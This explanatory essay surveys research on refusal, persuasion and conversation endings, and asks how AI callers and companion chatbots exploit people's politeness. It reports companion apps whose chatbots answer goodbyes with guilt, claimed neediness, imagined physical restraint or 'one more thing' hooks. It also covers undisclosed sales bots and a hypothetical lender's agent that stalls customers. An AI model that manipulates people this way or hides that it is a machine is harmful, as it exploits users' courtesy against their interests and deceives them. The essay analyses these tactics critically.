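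Letting people avoid a request is a better way to separate willingness from discomfort. Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman (2011) did this with Salvation Army fundraisers at a supermarket with two main entrances. Some fundraisers only rang a bell, and others also said "please give". The spoken request sharply increased the number of donors and the amount they gave. But when shoppers could use another entrance, between 26.2% and 32.6% of them avoided the fundraiser who spoke, while almost nobody avoided one who only rang a bell.

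Stefano DellaVigna, John List and Ulrike Malmendier (2012) left flyers on people's doors before a charity collector visited. When the flyer included a "do not disturb" box to tick, giving fell by 28% to 42%. From the whole experiment, they estimated that refusing a collector in person felt as bad as losing $3.80 when the charity was local and $1.40 when it was distant. Some of the money that charities collect at the door therefore comes from people who would have paid to be left alone. A phone call gives even less warning than a knock, because people often have to answer it to find out what it is about.

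People can find it harder to refuse a second request than the first. Daniel Newark and his colleagues found that askers are too pessimistic about people who have refused them once, because they expect them to refuse again. Some people give in the second time because they can't face saying no again. Few seem to do so when the second request follows immediately and is just as large, since only one person in 16 changed their mind about the zoo. But a caller who rings thousands of people can profit even if only a small number give in.

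Polite refusals can also give a caller something to argue with. Franklin Boster and colleagues (2009) distinguish a rebuff (a plain no) from an obstacle (a no with a reason). They proposed answering a rebuff with "why not?" to get a reason, and then disputing that reason. If a customer politely refuses a loan by saying "I can't afford it this month", the lender can offer a later first payment.

People's reluctance to refuse does a lot of good, because it means a lost or stranded person can usually get help from the first few strangers they ask. Flynn, interviewed in Stanford GSB's *Francis Flynn*, hoped his research would encourage people to ask for help more often, including people trying "to solicit funds". His advice is sound for someone who needs a favour and will take no for an answer, but it is just as useful to someone who makes a living from people's reluctance to say no.

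### When honesty makes advice harder to refuse

Regulators often try to protect people from biased advice by making advisers declare their interests. A financial adviser who earns commission on a fund has to tell the client, who can then trust the recommendation less. Experiments suggest that clients do trust it less, but may also feel more pressure to follow it.

In *The burden of disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found in six experiments that when advisers disclosed a conflict of interest, people trusted the advice less but could feel more pressure to comply. One reason is that the disclosure tells the client what the adviser wants. A client who would otherwise have turned down a fund on financial grounds alone now knows that refusing costs the adviser a commission, and may feel mean for doing so.

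*Insinuation Anxiety* (2018), by the same researchers, describes a second reason. Suppose a doctor invites a patient to join a drug trial. If the patient declines, the doctor will probably assume that the patient is cautious or happy with their present treatment. But if the doctor has just mentioned being paid for each recruit, declining may look like an accusation of corruption. Patients don't want to insinuate that, so they find it harder to say no. The researchers tested the idea in three experiments with medical scenarios and in a field experiment where both sides had money at stake. The field experiment is important because scenarios show how people expect to feel, which is weaker evidence than what they do.

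Reluctance to insult people by suspecting them is usually a good habit, since friends and colleagues could hardly work together if every disagreement implied an accusation. But this reluctance helps a dishonest adviser, who can admit his bias, get credit for candour and leave the client less free to refuse. On a sales call, "I'll be honest with you, I do get a bonus if you renew" could work this way.

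Sah and her colleagues also found that people felt less pressure when someone other than the adviser made the disclosure, or when the adviser didn't know they had seen it. It also helped if they could decide in private or change their minds later. If the caller tells a customer about the bonus and waits on the line for an answer, the customer has, at most, the chance to change their mind later.

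## Do people apply these norms to machines?

In the 1990s, researchers at Stanford University argued that people automatically follow the same social rules with computers as with each other, without believing that computers have feelings. This theory is known as Computers Are Social Actors. Reeves and Nass (1996) gave the example of a reader who gets a phone call asking what she thinks of their book. She would probably say it was fine if one of them called, but she might be less generous to someone else. They reported that people are likewise kinder to a computer that asks for feedback on itself.

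If the theory is right, a voice agent can benefit from people's courtesy even after telling them it is a machine; otherwise, it benefits only while they think it is human.

### The original experiments

In *Are people polite to computers?*, Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) describe an experiment with 30 Stanford students. A computer taught each student 20 facts about American culture, gave them a 12-question test and told them all that they had got eight right. It also praised its own teaching. The students then rated the session on 21 adjectives, such as "helpful" and "friendly". Ten students answered on the same computer, ten on an identical computer in another room, and ten on paper.

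Students who answered on the same computer gave an average score of 5.6, compared with 4.5 for those who used the other computer. Their scores also varied less, which the researchers took as a sign of white lies. The computer had no face or name and called itself "this computer", so little about it suggested a person. The team found the same pattern with a computer that spoke. Participants in these studies insisted they had not been polite to a machine.

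Fogg and Nass (1997), in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, tested whether people return a computer's favours. Participants used a computer to search for information, then helped either the same computer or a different one match a palette of colours to human perception. Those who helped the same computer did more work, worked longer, did better work and felt happier than those who switched. As in Regan's experiment with the Cokes, a good mood can't easily explain this, because people who switched computers had also just received help. Fogg and Nass also found signs of retaliation. According to The Dish's *Following Our Programming* (2013), people spent much less time on the colours when the computer had given them poor search results.

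Nass later reported that people in Japan also returned the favour to a second computer of the same brand as the first, but not to one of a different brand. This suggests that people can feel they owe something to the company behind a machine.

Moon (2000), in *Intimate Exchanges*, studied whether people confide in a computer that shares facts about itself. For example, the computer told people that users rarely needed its full speed, then asked about their biggest disappointment in life. People revealed more when the computer shared something first and when the questions became intimate gradually. A second experiment found that these exchanges could affect how people later behaved as consumers. *My name is Alexa. What's your name?* reports two later experiments with text and voice agents. When an agent traded personal details with people, they saw it as more human, which made them trust it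 more.

These experiments compared computers with other computers, or one way of programming an agent with another. They show that people give machines some courtesy, but not whether people are as courteous to machines as they are to each other. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) made that comparison in interviews and found that people made more effort to engage or appease an interviewer presented as human than one presented as a computer.

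### The politeness experiment repeated

In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) reports what she describes as the first direct replication of the politeness experiment. She followed the original scripts with 132 people at a Dutch university. People who rated the computer on that same computer and people who rated it on a different one both gave it an average of 5.7, and scores varied by about the same amount in each group.

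Heyselaar's sample was large enough to make this a serious challenge. It gave her an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, whereas the difference in the 1990s was about 1.6 standard deviations, judging by the original test statistic.

Heyselaar suggests that people treat a technology as a social actor only while it is new. The Stanford students used computers every day, but mainly for email and word processing, so a computer that praised itself was a novelty. She cites experiments in which people responded socially to a voice-activated navigation system in 2005 and to a lost robot asking for help in 2016. Other experiments she cites found no social response to a text chatbot in 2003 or to robots in 2021. These results support her explanation only loosely, because few people had much experience of chatbots in 2003.

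The original experiment may also have exaggerated the effect. It had only ten students in each group, so a difference had to be large to be statistically significant. If the real effect was small, it could have reached publication only if chance had inflated it. Heyselaar also suggests that people may now assume all computers are connected, and that her participants were therefore being polite on both machines. Both of her groups scored close to the original polite group, as this explanation predicts, but comparing raw scores across thirty years and two countries provides weak evidence.

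Researchers disagree about what this means for newer machines. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* (2026) describes a revised theory in which people gradually learn separate habits for dealing with machines. Many people already do this with phone menus, saying "billing" instead of "I wonder if you could help me with my bill". *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) predicts that people will keep applying social rules to language models, because these are still new and give stronger social cues than a desktop computer. People who have learned separate habits for machines can use them only if they realise they are talking to one.

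### Chinese borrowers and AI debt collectors

*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared human and AI callers at a large online lender in China. The borrowers had missed a loan payment between April 2021 and late 2022, when the lender's AI was much simpler than a current voice agent. It sorted each reply into one of seven categories and answered from a script. It asked for the money within two hours, recorded any promise to pay, and warned of consequences such as a damaged credit record. When one borrower said that a typhoon had left many people stranded, it asked him again to confirm that he would pay within two hours.

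The sample scripts include the lender's name but not the fact that the caller is an AI. But Choi and colleagues describe its synthetic voice as "easily recognized as not human", so most borrowers probably knew.

The lender's rules created a natural experiment. The AI permanently handled nearly all debts with 300 yuan (about $42) or less left to repay, while human callers took over larger debts by the sixth day. Someone who owes 299 yuan is probably very similar to someone who owes 301, so a jump in repayment at the cut-off shows the effect of the caller. The AI had collected 73% of the overdue amount after 30 days and 83% after a year, compared with 82% and 88% for the humans. The researchers counted later payments as worth slightly less in these figures.

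Over the long run, the gap was smallest for borrowers with good credit scores and largest for those with poor ones. Choi and colleagues suggest that people with good scores may mainly need a reminder, which an AI can give, while people who find it harder to pay need more persuasion.

The lender also ran a randomised trial on 147,424 larger debts where the borrower had fallen behind for a second time. Humans made all the calls to half of these borrowers. The AI called the other half from the second to the fifth day after the payment was due, and then humans took over. The table shows the share of the overdue amount that the lender had collected from each group, with the gaps adjusted for calendar month.

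| Days after the due date | AI first, then humans | Humans only | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.0% | 26.8% | 8.8 |
| 5 | 38.9% | 51.0% | 12.1 |
| 10 | 61.2% | 63.5% | 2.3 |
| 30 | 73.4% | 74.1% | 0.8 |
| 360 | 80.2% | 80.9% | 0.7 |

Human callers soon made up most of the difference, but a small gap remained a year later. Borrowers whom the AI had called first were also 2.3 percentage points more likely to miss their next monthly payment, and 1.3 points more likely to miss the twelfth. Choi and colleagues checked whether any ineffective first call would do lasting damage. Borrowers whose first call came on a weekend or from an inexperienced human also paid less at first, but they caught up within days. But even these calls worked much better than the AI's, so an equally ineffective human might have done the same lasting harm.

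### Promises to a machine

Callers tried to get borrowers to promise to pay, because people dislike breaking a promise. In the first call each borrower answered on the second day, 44.2% promised the AI and 65.0% promised a human. Borrowers also kept their promises to the AI less often, with 34.4% paying the same day, compared with 53.9% of those who promised a human. Among those who made no promise, the same-day payment rates were 21.7% after speaking to the AI and 27.9% after speaking to a human.

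These figures allow a rough estimate of whether the AI lost more from getting fewer promises or from getting weaker ones. The share of borrowers who paid the same day was:

$$\text{AI: } 0.442 \times 0.344 + 0.558 \times 0.217 = 0.273$$

$$\text{Human: } 0.650 \times 0.539 + 0.350 \times 0.279 = 0.448$$

The share of borrowers who paid would have risen only from 27.3% to about 30% if 65.0% had made promises to the AI but kept them no more often than they actually did. It would have risen to about 36% if borrowers had made the same number of promises but kept them as often as they did with humans. So the lender seems to have lost more because borrowers broke more of their promises to the AI than because they made fewer.

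This estimate assumes that promises cause payment, but people who intend to pay are also more willing to promise. A research assistant also checked 100 of the promises the AI had recorded and found that 16 had never been made. If the people in those 16 cases paid as often as those who made no promise, borrowers kept about 37% of their real promises to the AI, still far below 53.9%. The AI counted only promises to pay that day, while human callers counted promises to pay by the end of the next day. This difference should have made same-day payment less common after a promise to a human, but it was more common.

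Many borrowers seem to have felt that they made their promise to pay partly to the person on the phone, and felt this less when a machine called. This fits Gouldner's view of what creates an obligation. If they had thought of it as a promise to the lender, the caller should have made little difference, since they owed the same lender either way.

Humans had other advantages too. They called more often, averaging 6.1 calls per borrower on the second day compared with the AI's 4.8, but Choi and colleagues estimate that the longer time between the AI's calls explains only about 1.7 points of that day's 8.8-point gap. Human callers were also more likely to call a borrower's relatives or colleagues, which adds social pressure. But from April 2022 neither kind of caller did this before the fifth day, and the AI still collected 9.4 points less by the end of the fourth day.

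About the same share of AI and human calls ended within ten seconds, so borrowers weren't simply hanging up on the AI. But the AI's conversations averaged 28 seconds, compared with 47 for human callers. A human could discuss a late salary or a failed bank transfer, while the AI often repeated its request. The study therefore can't separate the effect of borrowers feeling less obliged to a machine from the effect of this AI's poor conversation. The lender upgraded the AI five times during the study, mainly to improve its understanding of speech, but a wide gap remained.

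### An imagined call in Europe

For *AI in Debt Collection* (2026), Goetze, Clajus and Stricker asked 3,514 people in eleven European countries to read the script of a phone call and imagine being the customer. The customer owes €89.99 for headphones, calls a debt collection agency and agrees to pay in instalments. Half of the participants read a call with a human and half read a call with an AI, which the instructions identified as an automated voice assistant. Clajus and Stricker work for PAIR Finance, a debt collection company that would benefit from customers accepting AI.

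The differences were small. The study's statistical model predicted that 90% of people would rate the human call as fair, compared with 87% for the AI call. The figures for empathy were 79% and 75%. Goetze and colleagues measured reciprocity by asking whether people would write a review if asked to after the call. The model predicted that 72% would do so with the human and 69% with the AI. This is a weak measure of returning a favour, since people also write reviews to complain. Trust in the information and willingness to pay did not differ significantly.

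The biggest difference was in stigma, which includes feeling judged. The predicted share was 19% with the human and 11% with the AI. People may pay partly to escape the shame of admitting to another person that they haven't, which may help explain why human collectors in China got more money. A borrower who can't pay may therefore find an AI easier to talk to, although the lender collects less.

However, the scripts differed in other ways too. The human told the customer that "it would have been better if you had contacted us earlier", while the AI thanked the customer for being honest. That reproach could account for some of the stigma. Customers also waited ten minutes for the human and ten seconds for the AI, yet people rated the two calls as almost equally efficient. This suggests that reading about a call conveys little of the experience of making one. The finding of no difference in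 willingness to pay is therefore weak evidence against the Chinese results, which came from people deciding what to do with their own money.

### A language model against professional fundraisers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found a large advantage for AI. In one experiment, people chatted by text with either Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, or one of 18 professional fundraisers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. Each person could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

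The fundraisers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person over the comparison group, and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence. More people gave something after talking to the AI, and those who gave donated more. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered the same people another £1 and found no lasting effect from either the AI or the fundraisers.

The researchers instructed the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Their experiments on political opinions suggest why this might work so well. The AI's replies in those experiments averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while champion debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it. Conversations with more checkable claims also changed opinions more, whether or not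 the claims were accurate.

Information is a less certain explanation for the donations, because the team didn't repeat the fundraising experiment with a slower AI. When people rated their chat partner, the AI's biggest leads were in helping them plan how to act and in building up their commitment step by step, and its lead in giving information about impact was smaller. But the AI scored higher on every question, so people may have given good marks to whoever had convinced them.

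The researchers did not tell people whether their chat partner was a human or an AI. If the AI wrote as much and as quickly as it did in the political experiments, many people probably guessed that it was an AI. But a fact about what a donation buys is just as useful when it comes from a machine, so the AI could succeed even if nobody felt they owed it anything.

### Why the results differ

The Chinese and British studies differ most obviously in the age of their technology. The debt collector followed a script and had trouble with unexpected answers, while Claude Opus 4.6 could respond to whatever a person wrote. A current voice agent would probably handle the borrower stranded by a typhoon much better, and might collect more as a result.

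The British study also took place in text, which probably favored the AI over the fundraisers. Fundraisers rely partly on people finding it uncomfortable to refuse them, and that discomfort is weaker in writing. An AI also loses much of its speed advantage when it has to speak. At an ordinary 150 words a minute, reading out 294 words takes about two minutes, and few people would listen that long without interrupting. A good voice agent may therefore be closer to a skilled human caller than the fundraising result suggests.

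The requests were also very different. People in the British study were deciding what to do with a £1 bonus, so a good reason could be enough to persuade them. The Chinese borrowers already knew they owed money, and more facts would not have helped them find it. The caller had to make them feel obliged to pay, which is harder for a machine if people feel less obliged to it.

These explanations overlap, and no experiment here varied one while holding the others constant. Still, the evidence suggests that an AI has less need to rely on people's sense of obligation when it can give them good reasons. In call A, where the agent asks to book a table, it may need only a clear request and accurate details. In call B, where a lender wants to sell another loan, a capable agent could give the customer more information or apply more social pressure, and the pressure may work better if the customer thinks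 the agent is human.

AI callers' disadvantage in China may shrink as their voices improve. Choi and colleagues warn that if people can no longer tell humans from machines on the phone, they may assume every caller is an AI and cooperate less with all of them. Human callers would then receive less courtesy than they do now.

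## Why is it hard to hang up, and do machines take advantage of it?

The Chinese borrowers in the study by Choi and colleagues were no more likely to hang up within ten seconds on the AI than on a human caller. Ten seconds is barely enough to learn who is calling, and someone with an overdue loan has good reason to find out what the lender wants. But people also stay on calls they would like to leave, because ending a conversation politely requires both people to cooperate.

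### How two people end a call

The ordinary rules of turn-taking allow someone to start speaking whenever someone else finishes, so they never end a conversation on their own. In *Opening up Closings*, Schegloff and Sacks (1973) used recordings of everyday talk to work out how people end conversations. A speaker who falls silent seems annoyed, and one who says goodbye without waiting for a reply seems brusque or angry.

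People usually deal with this in two steps. The first is a pre-closing, such as a drawn-out "we-ell" or an "okay" with a falling tone, which adds nothing to the subject. The speaker gives up their turn and lets the other person raise anything they haven't yet mentioned. If the other person raises something, the conversation may go on for a long time. In one 85-page transcript, the first possible pre-closing comes on page 20. If the other person just answers "okay", the two can move to the second step and exchange goodbyes, where the reply shows that the other person has understood and agrees to stop.

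This last chance to speak is useful because people often wait to mention something until it fits the conversation, and it may never fit. In one recording, two people had finished arranging a visit when one told the other that a woman they both knew had died.

It also lets one person keep the other on the line. A pre-closing works only if the other person has nothing to add, and even after both have said "okay", either can start again with "by the way". Since people normally wait for the goodbyes before they hang up, a polite person can be stuck for as long as the other keeps finding things to say. The firmest polite exit is "I gotta go", which can interrupt a subject and doesn't invite a new one, though the other person can still add something.

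The person who receives a call is in a weaker position to end it than the caller. Most business calls have one purpose, and both sides expect to finish once they have dealt with it. Schegloff and Sacks observed that if the person called tries to end the call and the caller doesn't go along, the caller may be unhappy with the outcome. Suppose the customer in call B, who doesn't want a new loan, says "Okay, well, thanks for letting me know." If the lender's agent replies "What if we lowered the monthly payment?", the customer learns that their answer wasn't good enough and may feel they owe a better one.

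Even a considerate opening can make it harder to leave later. Asking "Are you busy?" lets the other person leave immediately, but someone who says no may not get another natural chance for a while. This may be one reason more people agreed to a telephone survey after the caller asked whether he was disturbing them.

### How badly people time their endings

Adam Mastroianni, a psychologist then at Harvard, was getting ready for a party he didn't want to attend when he wondered whether everyone there would feel equally trapped. He calls this possibility a "conspiracy of politeness" in Experimental History's *Do conversations end when people want them to?* A 2021 paper of the same title, by Mastroianni and colleagues, tested the idea on 932 conversations by asking people when they had wanted to stop and when they thought their partner had. The partner was someone close to them in the first study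 and a stranger in the second.

Only about 2% of the conversations ended when both people wanted, according to the Harvard Gazette (2021). On average, the length people wanted differed from the actual length by about half the conversation, which would be about five minutes in a ten-minute conversation.

Those five minutes were not always unwanted, because some people would have liked to keep talking. *Nobody Knows When to Stop Talking* (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2018) reports early data from 133 pairs of strangers, in which almost half wanted to leave sooner and almost half never wanted to leave. People were also poor at guessing what their partner wanted, so staying on out of politeness might not have helped the other person.

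These results rely on people's own estimates of how much longer or shorter they wanted the conversation to be. Loughborough University notes that 88% of the conversations in the first study were between people who had known each other for at least a year. Friends chatting with no purpose may misjudge when to end a conversation more than a customer and a company do, since a business call has a task to finish.

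A commentary in The Conversation (2021) argued that the 2% figure is almost a cause for celebration, because it shows that people respond to each other's cues instead of leaving the moment they want to. This is a fair view of a conversation between friends, who each give up some time for the other, but it doesn't fit a sales call from an AI agent, where only the customer gives up time. An agent that never accepts a pre-closing can therefore keep customers on the line for as long as they feel too polite to hang up.

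### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

The best evidence that machines exploit goodbyes comes from companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends, romantic partners or sources of emotional support. Many of these apps make money from advertising, subscriptions or purchases, so the companies behind them benefit when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), a Harvard Business School working paper, examines what happens when a user tries to leave.

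The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots by searching three sets of conversations for 60 expressions such as "goodbye" and "gtg" ("got to go"). They found a farewell in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot; 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellness app; and 11.8% of 2,198 conversations from a loneliness study in which people talked daily to a companion built on GPT-4. Most conversations had no farewell, but longer ones were more likely to include one, and among the longest the share passed 50%.

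The team then tested how six popular apps responded to a goodbye. They used the language model GPT-4o to play the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with each chatbot and then sending a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The team collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers judged whether each one was manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
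| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37% leaves out Flourish. Across all 1,200 replies, the share was about 31%. The manipulative replies used six tactics:

- suggesting that the user was leaving too soon (34% of manipulative replies)
- implying that leaving would hurt the chatbot (21%)
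- pressing the user to answer a question (20%)
- hinting at something the user would miss (16%)
- describing physical restraint, such as grabbing the user's arm (13%)
- carrying on as if the user hadn't said goodbye (3%)

These add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

The audit doesn't show that the companies planned this. On three of the apps, the researchers chatted with popular characters, and on Character.ai users write many of the characters. A character whose author made him possessive may cling to people without any instruction from the company. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour comes from the companies' instructions or from how they trained the models.

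Flourish shows that a chatbot can hold a friendly conversation and still let people leave. None of the 200 replies sampled was manipulative, so its true rate of manipulative replies is probably below 1.5%. Flourish is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and it sold no premium extras at the time, so it had less to gain from keeping people online.

### Do these replies keep people talking?

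De Freitas and colleagues ran three experiments to test whether the tactics work and how they harm a company. They report a total of 3,300 American adults, but the final samples add up to 3,458.

In the first experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jessie. The researchers then told them to say goodbye, after which they could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. Jessie replied with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative lines taken from the audit. The table shows what people did next, on average.

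| Jessie's reply | Further messages | Further seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral: "Goodbye and take care" | 0.23 | 16 |
| Needy: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 |
| Leaving too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 |
| Pressing for an answer: "I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 55 |
| Restraint: "No, you're not going" | 1.59 | 63 |
| Something to miss: "I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 |

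All five lines kept people talking longer than the neutral goodbye did. The researchers' claim of up to 14 times more engagement comes from the increase in messages from 0.23 to 3.60, a ratio that is large partly because people who got the neutral goodbye sent almost no messages. The most effective line added between three and four messages and less than a minute and a half to the conversation.

This line works like "by the way" in conversation. The other person has to reply to hear the rest, and ignoring it would be rude. The researchers' measurements suggest that people stayed after this line mainly out of curiosity. Across all five lines, angrier people sent more messages and wrote more words but didn't stay longer, as we would expect if they were writing a quick complaint. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people continued. These findings about motives are less certain than the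 effects in the table, because people rated their feelings only after the conversation ended.

People didn't rate how much politeness had kept them in the conversation, but the transcripts suggest it played a part. The team read 250 conversations in which people replied to one of the manipulative lines. About 43% of these people answered politely, and 75% repeated that they were leaving. When Jessie pretended to grab one person's arm, that person offered to come back: "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST".

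Every participant knew that Jessie was an AI. Even if people no longer flatter a desktop computer, as Heyselaar found, some still soften a goodbye to a chatbot. But the experiment had no group that talked to a human, so it can't show whether participants were less polite to Jessie than they would have been to a person. The researchers also told participants to say goodbye, so some may have been happy to keep talking.

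The second experiment, with 1,160 people, tested whether people need to know a chatbot well before this works. The promise of "one more thing" worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. People who got it were more curious than those who got a neutral goodbye, but they didn't expect to enjoy continuing any more.

### What it costs the company

In the third experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from a fictional companion app and rated their reactions on a 100-point scale. Their average intention to stop using the app was 46 after a neutral reply, compared with 70 after the needy line and 74 after the restraint. Both lines also made people more likely to criticise the app to others and to think the company should be liable.

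By contrast, when the app promised "one more thing", people's intention to leave it was 43, about the same as after the neutral reply, even though they recognised the promise as more manipulative. A company that tested these lines only on engagement and complaints would therefore choose this one.

The experiment may underestimate how much the manipulative line puts people off. This time the neutral reply was a curt "Okay. That's all for now", which may also have annoyed people and made the manipulative line look better by comparison. Participants only imagined using the app, and they might have been less forgiving if a chatbot had really wasted their time every evening for a month.

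### The recordings that kept telemarketers talking

A machine can keep a person on the phone without understanding anything they say. People can transfer unwanted sales calls to Lenny, a set of recordings in the voice of a rambling old man. Sahin, Relieu and Francillon (2017) explain in *Using chatbots against voice spam* that the program has no speech recognition. It waits for about a second and a half of silence, then plays the next of its 16 recordings. After the last one, it goes back to the fifth.

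The researchers analysed 200 recordings of these calls. The callers, who included telemarketers, fundraisers and scammers, spent an average of 10 minutes and 13 seconds talking to Lenny. In 72% of the calls they heard some of Lenny's recordings more than once, but they said they were talking to a recording or an automated system in only 11 calls. Seven callers thought the old man had dementia or tried to reach his nurse.

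It is hard to hang up on Lenny because the program never accepts a pre-closing, such as "okay, well" followed by a pause. It plays another recording instead, which may be a request to repeat something or a story about Lenny's family. Sahin and colleagues, citing Schegloff and Sacks, advise builders of similar bots to start such stories with a phrase like "by the way".

Some callers still tried to end the call politely after several minutes of this. They pretended that they couldn't hear or had a meeting, and said they would call back. Others hung up without a proper goodbye, including 89% of scammers. Fundraisers were the most polite, perhaps because a charity has a reputation to protect.

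Ten minutes is probably well above Lenny's usual call length, because its operator chose which recordings to publish. Of the 19,402 calls in the system's logs, 78% lasted less than two minutes, many because of a forwarding fault or because no human caller came on the line. The 4,094 longer calls averaged 5.6 minutes. The callers also wanted money, so they had a reason to put up with an old man who kept saying yes. According to Kaspersky, two of the researchers later reported that telemarketers stayed on the line for about 12 minutes and scammers for about seven. Scammers may have decided sooner that Lenny would never do what they asked.

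### From a companion app to a stranger's phone

None of these studies tested how a commercial voice agent responds when someone tries to end a call, so we can only estimate how well the tactics would work there. The person called has no attachment to the agent, so "I need you" would sound absurd coming from a lender. But the most effective line in the experiments worked after only five minutes of acquaintance. A lender's version might be "Before you go, there's one more thing about your account." This could work even better than it did for Jessie, because a borrower may worry about missing something.

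Manners also matter more on the phone. Most people in the three sets of chatbot conversations left without saying goodbye, so the chatbot had no chance to respond and delay them. On a call, people who want to be polite have to say they are leaving, which gives the agent that chance. They also have to say it aloud while the agent waits for an answer.

However, people are used to getting out of sales calls. Sahin and colleagues cite a survey in which more than 90% of people said they don't listen to a telemarketer's whole offer, and instead decline politely or hang up. An agent that stalls to keep people on the line would therefore fail with most of them and profit from the few who find it hardest to be rude.

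Human telemarketers already make it awkward to hang up. In the Lenny recordings, they often asked questions that didn't include refusal as an option, such as whether a technician should come at 2:30 or at 4. One caller raising money for a political party offered a choice between $625 and $500, then between $425 and $375, and eventually between $250 and $100. An AI agent could learn the same tactic from a sales script or from recordings of successful calls.

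The cost of a human caller's time limits how long they can spend on one person. Sahin and colleagues put the cost of handling a customer at about 50 cents to a dollar a minute, or 15 to 20 cents at overseas call centres. Every minute spent on a reluctant customer also delays the next call. An AI agent can talk to many people at once, so its deployer has much less reason to let any of them go.

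## What changes when the caller says it is an AI?

An AI agent can press a reluctant customer for much longer than would be practical for a human caller, but it may lose that customer as soon as it says it is an AI. Companies have measured the effect of disclosure by having the same bot identify itself to some people and not to others. Disclosure reduced sales by four fifths in one experiment but did not reduce the number of interested customers in another.

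### Selling a second loan

*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) reports the experiment closest to call B, in which a lender offers a loan renewal. It randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to receive a sales call from a human worker or a voice bot, both following a tight script. *Are Chatbots Catching Up To Human Salesmen?* (Leeuwis) describes the set-up in more detail. The customers had good credit scores and had paid 11 of their 12 instalments. The caller offered to renew the loan and mentioned a promotion that would expire in 24 hours. The bot had a female voice and was trained on recordings from the company's call centre. 97% of customers did not notice that it was a machine.

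The bot sold as well as workers in the top fifth of the company's staff when it didn't disclose that it was a bot. Purchases fell by 79.7% when it disclosed this at the start, and Leeuwis reports that it then sold about as poorly as workers in the bottom fifth.

More than 56% of customers hung up after the disclosure, but this doesn't account for the whole loss. Suppose, for illustration, that an undisclosed agent in call B sells 100 renewals in 1,000 calls. With disclosure at the start, it sells:

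$$100 \times (1 - 0.797) \approx 20$$

Of the 1,000 customers, 560 hang up and 440 stay. If those 440 bought at the original rate of 10%, the lender would make 44 sales, but it makes only 20. Hang-ups account for 56 of the 80 lost sales, and the other 24 come from customers who stayed but were less willing to buy. The 56 is probably too high, because people who hang up are likely to be less interested in a loan to begin with, and some would have hung up on any caller.

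The lender could make up the loss by calling more people, since each extra bot call costs almost nothing, as INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019) points out. It would need about 4,900 calls to sell 100 renewals, and customers would hang up on more than 2,700 of them. The low cost per call makes disclosure more affordable for the lender, but many more people would have to answer the phone.

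Luo and colleagues found that customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt with it, and bought less because they thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The drop in purchases was smaller among customers who already had experience with AI. Fox School of Business' *Chatbots can help improve sales* (2020), a press release from Luo's university, adds that customers were happy to be rude once they knew they were talking to a bot. These customers showed little of the politeness that Nass and his colleagues believed people extend to computers.

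The researchers also tested later disclosure. When the bot waited until the customer had decided, it sold almost as well as the best workers, and Leeuwis advises marketers to do the same. But a disclosure made after the decision can't influence it, so this result is weak evidence about whether customers mind. Leeuwis reports that sales were worse when the bot disclosed at the end of the conversation, apparently while customers could still decide. Those customers had already heard the bot handle the call competently, so low expectations of a machine's knowledge are unlikely to be the only reason people refused.

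### Offering work to truck drivers

In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) found a much smaller loss. They worked with YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches truck drivers with loads, and randomly assigned 11,000 drivers to different versions of a call from its bot. The bot apologised for bothering the driver, asked whether he still drove a certain route and described a load. If he asked about money, it said someone would discuss the price with him later.

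Some versions of the bot introduced themselves as "an AI customer service". Some used interjections such as "mm-hmm", "well" and "super", and some used filler words such as "so, um" and "that, uh". The table shows how many drivers responded to the bot and how many showed any interest in the load. The percentages are approximate because they come from adding each effect in the study's online appendix to the model's baseline.

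| Version of the call | Responded | Showed interest |
|---|---|---|
| Plain speech | 85% | 35% |
| Plain speech, with disclosure | 74% | 36% |
| Interjections | 91% | 46% |
| Filler words | 92% | 55% |
| Interjections and filler words | 92% | 49% |
| Interjections and filler words, with disclosure | 87% | 50% |

In plain speech, disclosure lowered the share of drivers who responded by 11 percentage points, a relative fall of about 13%. It did not significantly change the share who were interested (95% confidence interval from about −2 to +4 percentage points). The conversations the platform lost seem to have been mainly with drivers who would have turned the load down.

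Interest is a much weaker outcome than a purchase. Judging from the sample sizes in the appendix, about 5,000 of the 10,703 drivers in the analysis showed some interest, and only 265 showed strong interest. Most of the interested drivers had done little more than agree to a call about the price.

### What the "ums" did

The truck experiment helps answer a question left over from Duplex about whether fillers keep people on the line by making speech easier to follow or by hiding the machine. Two groups of drivers heard the disclosure, but only one also heard the human-sounding speech. In that group, 87% responded and 50% showed interest, compared with 74% and 36% in the other. The benefit remained even though drivers had been told about the machine, which suggests that fillers don't work only by hiding it.

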